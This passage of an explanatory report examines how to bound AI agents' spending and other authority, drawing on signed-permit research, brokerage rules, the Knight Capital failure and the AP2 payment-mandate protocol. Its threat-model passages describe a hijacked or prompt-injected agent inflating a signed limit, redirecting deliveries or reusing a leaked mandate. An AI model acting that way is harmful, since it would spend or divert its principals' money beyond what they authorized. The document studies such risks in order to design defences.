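These tools can also revoke permissions granted through older ones. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* describes a permission that lets an application revoke a user's token allowances periodically or during an attack. An agent that holds only this permission can cancel allowances but can't spend anything.

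### When a signed limit allows more than it seems to

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a permission can match the buyer's instructions in every visible field and still be too broad. A buyer tells an agent to pay a coffee merchant at most 25 USDC by Friday. The wallet signs a "permit", a signed approval message, with the right merchant, amount, token and deadline. But the deadline limits only when somebody may submit the permit. Submitting it creates an ordinary allowance with no end date. A thief who gets the merchant's key a month later can send the buyer's 25 USDC anywhere.

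You and colleagues therefore propose judging a signed object by everything it makes possible. Let Auth(σ) be all the sequences of transfers that anybody holding the object σ could cause, and let M be all the sequences the buyer's instructions allow. The object is safe only if

Auth(σ) ⊆ M

In the earlier notation, this requires that P contain nothing the grantor didn't want at grant time. A plain approval fails this requirement whatever amount the owner enters, because the spender picks the recipient. A delegation can meet it, but its conditions can also combine to permit something the owner didn't want. Suppose the owner requires the merchant's address as the first input to any function the agent calls, but allows both `transfer` and `approve`. The agent can then approve the merchant, who can send the tokens to anyone.

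The researchers built a program that computes these possibilities and tested it on 2,130 signed objects, of which 1,680 allowed at least one forbidden transfer. The program rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. A conventional check of the visible fields and expiry, combined with a list of permitted addresses, accepted 265 of the 1,680. Simulating the intended payment, as many wallets do, accepted half of the 1,680. The researchers generated the objects themselves, so the results show which mistakes each check misses but don't measure how often real wallets make them.

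The test compares a permission with fixed instructions. If the buyer stops drinking coffee, a perfectly narrow permission to buy it still passes.

### How many people use them

It is unclear how many agents hold limited keys. The closest figures are for EIP-7702, a May 2025 change to Ethereum that lets an ordinary account adopt smart-contract code. This is one way to get the smart account that MetaMask's new permissions require. Li and colleagues counted 6.68 million such adoptions by more than 1.85 million accounts up to February 2026.

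About 70% of them pointed to contracts built for theft. These contracts forward any ether that arrives to the thief, so somebody else's payment to the victim triggers the theft. The malicious code was not promptly revoked or replaced on more than 600,000 accounts. These numbers are little guide to ordinary users' choices, and they aren't evidence that limited keys are popular. A thief who already has an account's private key can install the code without the owner, and *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) also found bursts of activity that looked automated. The adopted code has full authority over the account until the owner revokes it, so a user may have to grant a very broad permission to get the narrow ones.

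MetaMask's feature is itself recent. MetaMask's earlier documentation required Flask, a separate build for developers, while the current version works in the ordinary wallet.

### Does exact enforcement solve the problem of scope?

A spending cap in a smart account holds whatever the agent does, which solves a part of the problem that OAuth handles badly. The owner still has to trust the code, and ERC-7715 acknowledges that this includes the wallet's own software. But this takes less trust than relying on a language model to stay within a budget.

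The cap can cover only data available to the contract, though, which for a payment contract means tokens. The contract can limit the office to $900 every 28 days, but it can't check whether the money bought 20 boxes or ten, or whether they arrived. More elaborate code could use stock counts and delivery records, but it would then depend on whoever supplies them, as MakerDAO depended on its price feed.

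*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests placing spending caps, permitted recipients and time limits as close to the wallet as possible, while judgments about what a mandate means or when to escalate will often remain outside the blockchain. For the office, the contract would enforce the $900 cap, and a person or another program would decide whether this month's order still makes sense. If that judgment is wrong, the office can lose up to $900 each period until somebody notices.

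## What do trading mandates show about limits on automatic action?

Investors gave brokers standing permissions long before smart contracts existed. A stop order tells a broker to buy or sell a stock once its price reaches a set level. Discretionary authority lets a broker choose trades for a customer's account. Trading firms also let algorithms send orders to the market all day, faster than any person can follow.

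| | Stop order | Discretionary account | A firm's trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The customer, who picks the stock, the number of shares and the trigger price | The customer, in a written authorization, and the regulator, which bans excessive trading | The firm |
| What stays open | The price of the sale | What to trade, when and at what price | The size, timing and destination of each order |
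| Who checks | The broker checks the trigger, but nobody checks the sale price | A supervisor at the brokerage firm | Automated controls that the firm has to run |

### Broad authority on paper, narrow authority for a day

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires more formality when a broker's authority is broader. Under its *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, before a broker can choose a customer's trades, the customer must authorize a "stated individual or individuals" in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. Someone at the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The firm must also review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent, given the customer's resources and the character of the account.

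A customer who says "buy 200 shares of this company, at whatever moment and price you think best" gives much less away. The customer has fixed the security and the amount, so the broker needs no written authorization under the rule. But this authority normally ends with the business day, unless the customer signs and dates a specific statement to the contrary. (Some orders from institutional investors are exempt from that time limit.)

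The rule sets an expiry for time-and-price discretion but none for full discretion, which is broader. This is probably because a customer can give time-and-price discretion in a phone call. A week later the price has moved, and the customer and the broker may remember the call differently.

The paper agent's permission fixes the product and the quantity, but it leaves open the supplier, the kind of paper and the number of orders over a year. A broker with that much latitude would probably need the written form, and a second person would look at every order. That person would notice orders on consecutive mornings even if each was within $900, because the rule's test covers frequency as well as size. However, approval comes after the broker has entered an order, so the office might owe for the second order before anyone objected.

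### A stop order in a falling market

Suppose an investor owns 200 shares worth $50 each and places a stop order at $45, hoping to lose no more than $5 a share. After bad news, the stock trades at $44.90, which turns the stop order into a market order, an instruction to sell at once for whatever buyers will pay. Other investors had stop orders at similar prices, and their sales have already used up the best offers, so the investor's shares sell to the remaining buyers at lower prices.

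| Buyer's price | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $44 | 50 | $2,200 |
| $41 | 50 | $2,050 |
| $33 | 100 | $3,300 |
| Total | 200 | $7,550 |

The average is $37.75 a share, and the investor receives $1,450 less than 200 shares would have brought at $45. The sale at $33 can also set off other people's stop orders at $40 and $35. If the stock is back at $48 by lunchtime, the investor has sold near the bottom for no good reason. (The example leaves out the pauses that US exchanges impose after sharp price moves, which make such a fall slower but don't rule it out.)

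The $45 trigger determined when the broker could sell, but it set no minimum price. An investor who wants a minimum can place a stop-limit order, for example with a trigger of $45 and a limit of $43. In this market, the order would sell 50 shares at $44 and leave the other 150 unsold. Keeping those shares helps the investor if the stock recovers but hurts if it keeps falling to $20. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19* (2016) warns of this trade-off. The manager faces the same one when lowering the price limit on paper.

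### What happened on August 24, 2015

On that Monday, the broad US market was already down about 5% before trading opened. In the first half hour, market orders on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) accounted for 6.5 times as many shares as in an average July session, according to the exchange's report, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Many of these orders appeared to come from stop orders. At the same time, the number of shares on offer at the best prices fell by 35% in the top 100 NYSE stocks and by around 80% in two of the most heavily traded funds.

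Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, analyzed the auctions that reopened trading after pauses on NYSE Arca, the main exchange for listed funds. They presented the results at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016). More than 90% of the significant imbalances in those auctions came from market orders while the market was falling, and from orders with a price limit while it was recovering. A few very large companies' shares fell by as much as 15 or 16% in about a minute.

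None of these figures counts stop orders directly. NYSE Arca didn't accept stop orders, so brokers watched for the trigger themselves and then sent an ordinary market order. The data therefore show that sellers who had set no price drove much of the fall in those auctions, but not how many of them had meant to sell that morning. Individual accounts suggest that some hadn't. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a financial adviser whose stop orders were set to limit losses to 15% but sold at a loss of about 30%.

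SEC staff also warned that a brief dip in price can trigger a sale the investor wouldn't have wanted, without any lasting change in the company's value. At the same SEC meeting, Jeff Brown of the broker Charles Schwab said customers place stop orders and forget about them. A sudden drop then triggers a sale after they have changed their minds, which is an example of drift in the grantor's aims.

### Why the New York Stock Exchange dropped two kinds of order

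In November 2015, NYSE told traders that it would accept no new stop orders or "good till cancelled" orders from February 26, 2016, and would cancel existing ones (*Elimination of Stop and GTC order types*, 2015). A good-till-cancelled order has a price limit but no end date, so it stays in force until somebody trades against it or the customer withdraws it.

The exchange gave its formal explanation in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2015). It said the purpose was to simplify the rules, and added that stop orders can worsen volatility and lead to sales far from the quoted price. Once good-till-cancelled orders ended, the broker who entered an order would have to monitor it rather than leave it at the exchange until it traded.

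The change removed less than it seemed to, because brokers already held the vast majority of stop orders and, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, could go on offering them. Investors lost one place to leave such an order. The move still has some merit, since a broker knows the customer and can warn them, which an exchange can't easily do.

In May 2016, FINRA issued advice rather than a ban. It suggested that brokers make the stop-limit order the default and consider blocking triggers near the open and close of trading. It also suggested that good-till-cancelled stop orders could expire after 90 days, with a notice telling customers to set a new price and re-enter the order if they still wanted it. This takes more effort than clicking "renew", because customers have to look at the current price to choose a new one.

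### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A stop order fires once, but the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, ran a program that could fire thousands of times a second. The program split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. Each parent order set a limit on the total, so the child orders for a 1,000-share purchase should never buy more than 1,000 shares between them.

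The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

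In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code was activated by the same flag on certain orders that had activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without counting them. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

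Knight had information in several places that it could have used to stop the trading. Another system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but didn't pass that to the program sending the child orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which staff generally didn't read because Knight hadn't designed such messages as alerts. The unexplained trades were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits, so they had to remember them.

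Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started on those too.

### The market access rule

US regulators had already written a rule for this danger. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to stop an order before it gets there if the order

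- would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the firm past a preset capital limit, counting all their orders together;
- has a price or size outside set bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- looks like a duplicate.

The broker must generally manage these controls directly, so customers can't switch them off for their own orders. The broker chooses the thresholds. It must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

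Knight had concluded in its own compliance review that it met the rule. As the SEC describes it, the review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

An earlier mistake at Knight is a good argument for limits on totals. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million that Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but this didn't help ten months later because the Power Peg failure had an unrelated cause. A firm-wide cap could have reduced both losses without anyone foreseeing either cause.

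Such caps also have a drawback. Market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) told the NYSE's interviewers that they would have liked to buy more as prices fell on the morning of August 24, 2015. One reason they gave for holding back was the automated risk limits they had set to comply with the market access rule. Stacey Cunningham, the exchange's chief operating officer, said the limits briefly took many of them out of the market. The firms were describing their own behavior and had other reasons to be cautious, but this is a believable example of limits that protect each firm while leaving fewer buyers for everybody's stop orders.

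The Knight case shows the weakness of keeping a limit inside the program it is supposed to restrain. Power Peg's counter worked as a limit on the total until someone rearranged the code. One disaster at a firm without working controls can't show how often good controls succeed, because an order that a control blocks rarely makes the news.

### The same limits on the paper order

The office could put a small ordering program between the agent and its three suppliers. It would hold the supplier credentials, and the agent couldn't order any other way or change the program's settings. The table shows how three limits would apply to the orders from four mornings and to a habit of buying the $44 glossy paper instead of the $28 plain.

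| Limit in the ordering program | Orders on four mornings | Glossy paper all year |
|---|---|---|
| $900 an order | Allows all four | Allows every order |
| One order in seven days, then ask the manager | Stops the second | Allows every order |
| $11,700 a year | Allows all four | Allows all 13, for $11,440 |

The rate limit helps most here. It also reduces the damage from a stuck shelf sensor, but it works only if the program counts orders when the agent places them. Knight's position limits for its trading groups didn't include orders still waiting in the market, and the office could easily make the same mistake. Delivery takes four days, so a program that counted only delivered boxes would let all four orders through. A cap on payments would also come too late if the supplier bills after delivery.

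The yearly total is too high to catch the glossy paper because the manager based it on the highest permitted price. A lower cap over a shorter period works better. A cap of $1,900 every twelve weeks allows three orders of plain paper ($1,680) but not three of glossy ($2,640). The program would stop the third glossy order, and the office would have wasted $640 instead of $4,160 over the year.

This cap will sometimes block an order the office needs. If plain paper rises to $34, for example, three orders cost $2,040, and the program will block the third. It therefore makes sense for the program to ask the manager about any order that would exceed the lower cap, and to keep $11,700 as the hard limit. The program also needs a record of cancellations. Otherwise, if a supplier cancels an order, the agent can't replace it for a week without asking.

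### AI agents in customer accounts

Rule 3260 doesn't mention software, and its latest listed amendment took effect in May 2019. How it applies to an AI agent depends on who runs the agent.

If a brokerage firm runs an agent that picks trades for customers, the firm is exercising discretion. The customer must give written authorization to a stated individual, which in ordinary English means a person, so the firm would seem to need a named employee who holds that authority and is responsible for how the agent uses it. Someone would also have to approve each order promptly in writing. That is a real check on an agent that trades a few times a month, but if the agent trades hundreds of times a day, the approver would probably accept orders as automatically as Claude Code's users accept permission prompts.

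If the customer runs the agent and connects it to the account, most of these protections no longer apply. Rule 3260 restricts brokers and their staff, and here the customer has given authority to their own software. The rule therefore doesn't require a written authorization that names the agent, or a supervisor who looks for excessive trading.

The market access rule still applies, because it covers both the orders a broker sends to the market for customers and the orders customers send through the broker's connection. The broker has to check them whether a person or an agent entered them. But the rule is meant to protect the broker, other firms and the market from orders that somebody can't pay for or sent by mistake. A customer with $50,000 in cash can pay for $50,000 of a single stock, so an agent that buys it may stay within every limit even if the customer would have hated the idea.

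Customers who want a tighter limit have to create one. The simplest is a separate cash account with, say, $2,000 in it, no borrowing, and no way for the agent to move in more money. The agent can then lose at most $2,000.

### Actions without a price or a quantity

Trading suits this kind of limit unusually well because every order has a price and a quantity. A program can multiply the two, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The same is true of orders for office paper and many of the purchases that consumers authorize with payment mandates.

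Much of what a general-purpose agent does can't be added up like this. An agent that answers the office's mail might send 50 replies in a day, and a limit of 50 would count them all equally, even if 49 were harmless acknowledgments and the other accepted a five-year contract. A cap on deleted files has the same flaw, since one file may be a duplicate and another the only copy of the customer records. Counting actions still catches a runaway loop, which is roughly what Knight had, but it does little to catch a single bad action.

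Brokers also have an obvious place to put the check, just before an order leaves for the exchange. But an agent with an email account, a browser and a company credit card can buy paper in three ways, and the ordering program described above controls only the purchases that go through it. The office has to remove the other routes or limit each one.

When nobody can put a monetary value on an action, the office can limit what a single action can do. The mail agent could draft any reply but send only acknowledgments from a fixed template. A person would send everything else.

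## How can a user authorize a purchase whose details are not yet known?

The manager can decide today which suppliers and prices are acceptable, but can't know which supplier will have paper next week or what it will charge. An ordinary card payment avoids this problem because the buyer sees the final total before clicking "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces that click with two signatures. The user signs an "open mandate" that sets limits on the purchase. Once the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase alone. The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the open one.

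AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* (version 0.2) assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the one that shops for the user. The limits therefore have to hold even if somebody else has taken control of the agent.

### From the manager's signature to a receipt

AP2 separates what the agent may buy from what it may pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the "credential provider" (for example, a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. For an order from Northside, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* would be:

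1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows the manager both drafts. The manager confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it.
3. When the stock falls below 10, the agent fills a cart at Northside. Northside returns a signed checkout that lists the products and the total.
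4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of Northside's signed checkout, so neither works for a different cart. Another hash ties each closed mandate to its open one.
5. The wallet checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and issues a payment token.
6. The agent gives Northside the token and the checkout mandates. Northside checks that the cart is the one it signed and that it meets the manager's limits, then starts the payment.
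7. Northside's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
8. The processor and Northside each return a signed receipt.

The trusted surface is necessary because the agent writes the mandates that the manager signs. A hijacked agent could ask for a limit of $9,000 instead of $900, and the manager can catch this only on a screen the agent doesn't control. Like an OAuth consent screen, that screen helps only if the manager reads it.

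The mandate may carry the signature of the agent's provider instead of the manager's. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, the manager signs with a digital credential from an issuer the merchant trusts, such as a bank. In the other, the agent's provider runs the approval screen and signs once the manager has agreed. The second arrangement doesn't require the manager to have a credential, but Northside then has to rely on the provider's claim that the manager consented.

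A merchant or wallet that doesn't recognize a limit must treat the purchase as failing it. This is safer than the behavior of an older OAuth service, which ignores any constraint it can't read. The merchant can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the manager may then approve the exact cart. But this rule also slows the spread of new kinds of limit. If somebody invents a limit on delivery dates, a mandate that contains it won't work unattended at any supplier that doesn't support it.

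Open mandates should also be short-lived. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest validity period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour.

The receipts record whether Northside and its processor accepted or refused the purchase, and each contains a hash of the closed mandate. In a dispute, whoever has the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes and check the purchase against the limits again. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep this evidence or who bears the loss. Even a receipt for an accepted order doesn't show that the paper arrived.

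The Universal Commerce Protocol is a standard for shopping through agents. Under its *AP2 Mandates Extension*, once both sides have agreed to use AP2 in a session, neither may return to an ordinary checkout, and the merchant must refuse to complete the sale without a checkout mandate. But ordinary checkout remains open at merchants that don't support AP2, so an agent that also has the company's card number can buy there without any mandate.

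### One paper order and two carts

Suppose 11 boxes are left on Monday, January 4, 2027, and the manager signs a mandate for the next order that is valid until the end of Sunday. In simplified form, the open checkout mandate could look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "northside", "name": "Northside Paper" }]
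    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "paper",
        "acceptable_items": [{ "id": "NP-100", "title": "Plain paper, box" }],
        "quantity": 20
      }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1799625600
}
```

The other two suppliers and their products would be further entries in the same lists. The open payment mandate has the money limits, in cents:

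```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 90000 },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "northside", "name": "Northside Paper" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open checkout mandate)"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
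  "exp": 1799625600
}
```

AP2 has no limit on the price of a single box, but none is necessary here. The quantity must be exactly 20, so a total of $900 is $45 a box. On Wednesday, the agent tries one of two carts.

| Check | Who makes it | 20 boxes of plain at $28 | 20 boxes of glossy at $44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right agent signed, and the mandate hasn't expired | Wallet and Northside | Passes | Passes |
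| The total is at most $900 | Wallet | Passes ($560) | Passes ($880) |
| The seller is on the list | Wallet and Northside | Passes | Passes |
| The cart has exactly 20 boxes of a listed product | Northside | Passes | Fails |

Northside has to refuse the glossy paper and return a receipt with an error. By then the wallet has already issued a token, because the payment mandate doesn't list the goods, but the token is tied to the refused checkout. If the agent had tried to buy plain paper at $46, the wallet would have refused the payment because the total would have been $920.

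Northside therefore runs the check that stops the sale of the glossy paper, even though it would earn $320 more by selling it. If Northside skipped the check, the signed mandates could be used to prove that afterward, but only if somebody at the office noticed the wrong paper and complained.

Listing exact products solves the glossy problem but narrows the permission. If Northside replaces NP-100 with an identical product under a new number, or has only 15 boxes left, the agent can't buy. AP2 also can't match one open checkout mandate against several smaller orders.

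The mandate omits two of the manager's conditions. AP2 has no limit for "only when stock is below 10", so the agent could order on Monday afternoon with 11 boxes still in stock. AP2's two checkout limits cover merchants and products, but not the delivery address. A hijacked agent could therefore send 20 boxes of the right paper to someone else's address, unless Northside delivers only to the address on the office's account.

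### Who keeps the running total?

The manager wanted to give permission once for the whole year. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two limits for repeated use. A recurrence limit sets how often the agent may pay, from daily to annually or on demand, and can cap the number of payments. A budget sets the most that all the payments together may come to. The office could add these two entries to its payment mandate and move the expiry date to the end of the year:

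```
{ "type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "BIWEEKLY", "max_occurrences": 13 },
{ "type": "payment.budget", "max": 11700.00, "currency": "USD" }
```

"Monthly" allows 12 orders a year, which bring only 240 boxes, and the office uses 260. "Biweekly" prevents the agent from ordering on four mornings in a row if it means every two weeks, but AP2 doesn't define the word, and it can also mean twice a week.

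The specification has other gaps of this kind. A payment passes if the cap on occurrences is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", so a cap of 13 would allow a fourteenth order if that count leaves out the payment under review. The maximum for a single payment is in cents, yet its example is 100.50, and the budget example appears to be in dollars. A developer who confused cents with dollars could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. Approved payments add to the running total, but no rule subtracts refunds, so an order that Northside cancels would still use up part of the budget.

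More fundamentally, both limits depend on past payments. A signature can prove that the manager set a budget of $11,700, but not how much of it is left. AP2 requires a running count of the spending but does not assign this task to one party. The credential provider is the obvious candidate because it has to check every limit in the payment mandate. But if the agent can pay through two wallets, each may have a record of only its own payments. The office can reduce this risk by adding another AP2 limit that restricts the mandate to one card.

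Software that checks mandates may not yet track how much an agent has spent or how many purchases it has made. Farigate, which sells such a checker, says in its documentation that the product records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't enforce them. A wallet that relied on it would have to keep those totals itself or, under AP2's rules, refuse the payment as unverifiable.

A mandate meant for a single purchase has even weaker protection against reuse. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt was refused. The documentation suggests enforcing this with ordinary code that holds the agent's key and inspects each closed mandate before signing it, but that code is on the agent's side. Wallets, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject a second purchase, which in technical standards means they can choose whether to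 do so. If the agent's key leaked, a thief could present the January mandate to all three suppliers, and AP2 wouldn't require anyone to notice the reuse. Adding a budget of $900 would help, because the payment side must check a budget.

Read literally, the rule against reuse also conflicts with the recurrence limit. It bars the agent from using an open mandate again after a successful purchase, which the recurrence limit is meant to allow. The checkout mandate has no recurrence limit of its own. AP2's designers evidently had one-time tasks in mind, such as buying concert tickets when they go on sale, and the protocol's support for standing permissions is incomplete.

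The card networks are working on a way to track purchases against what a consumer has authorized. EMVCo, the technical body that American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own, published a draft framework on September 1, 2026. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register what a consumer authorized and look up its current state (EMVCo, 2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases stay within the limit, but a fourth exceeds it, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. With a shared record, the card issuer could see this before paying. The record's operator would also learn a good deal about what people have asked their agents to buy.

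### Yossif's six requirements

In July 2026, Yossif set out six requirements for any system that connects an agent's action to limits a person signed earlier. The first five are mandatory and the sixth is recommended.

| Requirement | Does AP2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Cryptography ties the details of the action to the signed limits | Yes, for purchases. The closed mandate contains hashes of the cart and of the open mandate |
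| Someone other than the agent can check the action and always get the same answer | Yes for price, seller and products, but not for budgets and recurrence |
| Anything outside the limits, or impossible to verify, counts as unauthorized | Mostly. Unknown limits fail, but rejecting a reused mandate is optional |
| An outsider can verify the result from the evidence alone | Partly. If the agent's provider signs for the user, the outsider has to trust that company about consent |
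| The system works with any transport, agent software and type of action | Partly. AP2 allows other credential formats, but it covers only payments |
| Some limits return the decision to the person | Partly. A merchant can call the user back, but the user can't set a threshold for this |

AP2 falls short of the second requirement partly because the requirement itself is flawed. Yossif wants the same action and mandate to produce the same verdict at any verifier. But under the same mandate, a $900 order should pass in January and fail once the office has spent $11,000, so no system that enforces a budget can satisfy the requirement as written. The requirement would have to be changed to "the same action, mandate and payment history". Someone would then have to ensure that all verifiers have the same history, which is the problem EMVCo is trying to solve.

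AP2 doesn't meet the sixth requirement, which is the one a cautious manager would miss most. None of its limits lets a user say "ask me about anything over $600". The documentation lets a merchant ask for confirmation when the merchant isn't sure it can meet the user's request, for instance because the user didn't name a specific product. The seller therefore decides when the buyer should reconsider. AP2 lets developers define new types of limit, so somebody could add an escalation limit without changing the basic design.

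Yossif offers requirements and no design, so nobody has shown that one system can meet all six.

### Exporting data under a signed limit

Yossif objects to payment mandates mainly because their limits concern amounts, payees and payment methods, which have no equivalent in most other actions. For example, a $900 limit would not restrict an agent's export of customer records to the office's accountants.

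AP2's designers reply that the model "could be applied more generally in the future", and its structure does work for permissions other than purchases. The manager could sign an open mandate that allows the agent to export the names and order dates of up to 500 customers to the accountants' server once a month. The agent would close the mandate for one export, and the customer database would check the request and return a receipt.

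But someone would have to define each of those limits and persuade database makers to check them, without the card networks to push for a common vocabulary. Yossif is right that the vocabulary doesn't transfer. The cap of 500 customers would also protect less than a cap of $900, because an export can't be refunded and the cap, like one on emails or deleted files, doesn't limit the damage.

### Direct debits, variable payments and e-mandates

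People authorized payments of unknown size long before AI agents existed. For example, a household lets its electricity company collect each month's bill, whatever the amount. These older systems rely more on notice and refunds than AP2 does, and less on precise limits.

| System | Limit on the amount | Before a payment | If the payer objects afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK direct debit | None | Notice of a change, normally ten working days ahead | The bank refunds any error in full and at once |
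| European (SEPA) direct debit for consumers | None, unless the payer asks the bank to set one | Notice, normally 14 days ahead | Refund within eight weeks, without giving a reason |
| UK variable recurring payment | Per payment and per period | Nothing further from the payer | Ordinary rules on unauthorized payments |
| Indian e-mandate | A fixed amount or a maximum | Notice at least 24 hours ahead, and fresh authentication above a threshold | The card issuer's complaint procedure |
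| AP2 open mandate | Per payment, and a budget if the user sets one | Nothing further from the payer | The card network's dispute rules |

A direct debit is a reckless permission by AP2's standards, because the company decides how much to take. It works because the payer can undo a payment. In Europe, the payer has eight weeks to claim a refund and doesn't have to show that the company broke the terms. The period is 13 months for payments nobody authorized. Because the payer can see a payment before deciding whether it is what they wanted, the original permission doesn't have to anticipate everything. The refund doesn't cancel the debt, so a customer who has used the electricity still owes for it. Businesses that use the separate SEPA scheme for companies give up the refund right for payments they authorized.

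Variable recurring payments are the older payment method most similar to an AP2 mandate with a budget. The customer approves a payee, a maximum for each payment and a maximum for each period, such as a week or a month, and logs in to the bank once to confirm. After that, the bank checks each payment and keeps the total, a role that is clearly the bank's because all the money leaves one account there. The UK's competition regulator required the nine largest banks to offer these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has since worked on extending them to bills. Variable recurring payments started without an equivalent of the direct debit guarantee.

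Under India's rules, a customer must pass an extra authentication step to set up an e-mandate. The card issuer then sends a notice at least 24 hours before each charge, and the customer can stop that charge or cancel the whole mandate. Charges above a threshold need fresh authentication. AP2 has no escalation limit of this kind. The Reserve Bank of India raised India's threshold to 15,000 rupees (about $190 at the time) in June 2022, and to 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit-card bills in December 2023.

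The notice is possible only when somebody knows a day ahead that a payment is coming. In August 2024, the Reserve Bank dropped it for automatic top-ups of toll tags and transit cards, which happen when the balance falls below a level the customer has chosen. A driver at a toll gate can't wait 24 hours. The paper order has the same kind of trigger but can wait a day, since nine boxes last almost two weeks and delivery takes four days. If the manager got a message the day before each order, they could easily spot and cancel the second of the four morning orders, and they would have only about 13 messages a year to read.

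### How far along are AP2 and the card networks?

PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls AP2 a foundation that the working group will evaluate and develop further, so the final standard may differ from version 0.2.

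AP2 seems to be little used so far. Its code samples use mock payment providers, and according to its documentation, the protocol is expected to become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to agents. Lumar (2026), a company that assesses websites' readiness for agents, found early pilots in July but no verified production use by an outside company.

Mastercard's counterpart is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and also gave to FIDO. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes it as aligned with AP2 but meant to work with other agent platforms and payment networks. When the consumer is absent, Verifiable Intent gives the merchant information for deciding whether to ask for more confirmation. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, instead lets a merchant recognize an approved agent by its signed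 web requests. This helps the merchant tell a shopper's agent from a malicious bot but doesn't limit what the agent may spend.

Comments on EMVCo's draft closed on September 30. The draft is not yet binding, though EMVCo's specifications already underlie much of the world's card system. EMVCo also acknowledges a risk of fragmentation among the many agent-payment protocols, and Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working in September to make theirs compatible, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026).

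Consumers may be less eager than the payment networks to let agents pay. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which 56% of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize the payment.

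## When should an agent's permission be checked or renewed?

AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as its task needs, but the task of keeping an office stocked with paper never ends. The manager can either sign a new mandate every few weeks or leave one in force and find another way to notice when it no longer fits. Four approaches are common, and an office can combine them.

| Approach | In the paper example | A failure it leaves open |
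|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a fixed time | The permission lapses each quarter unless the manager renews it | The office moves in the first week of the quarter, and the agent sends 20 boxes to the old address until the last |
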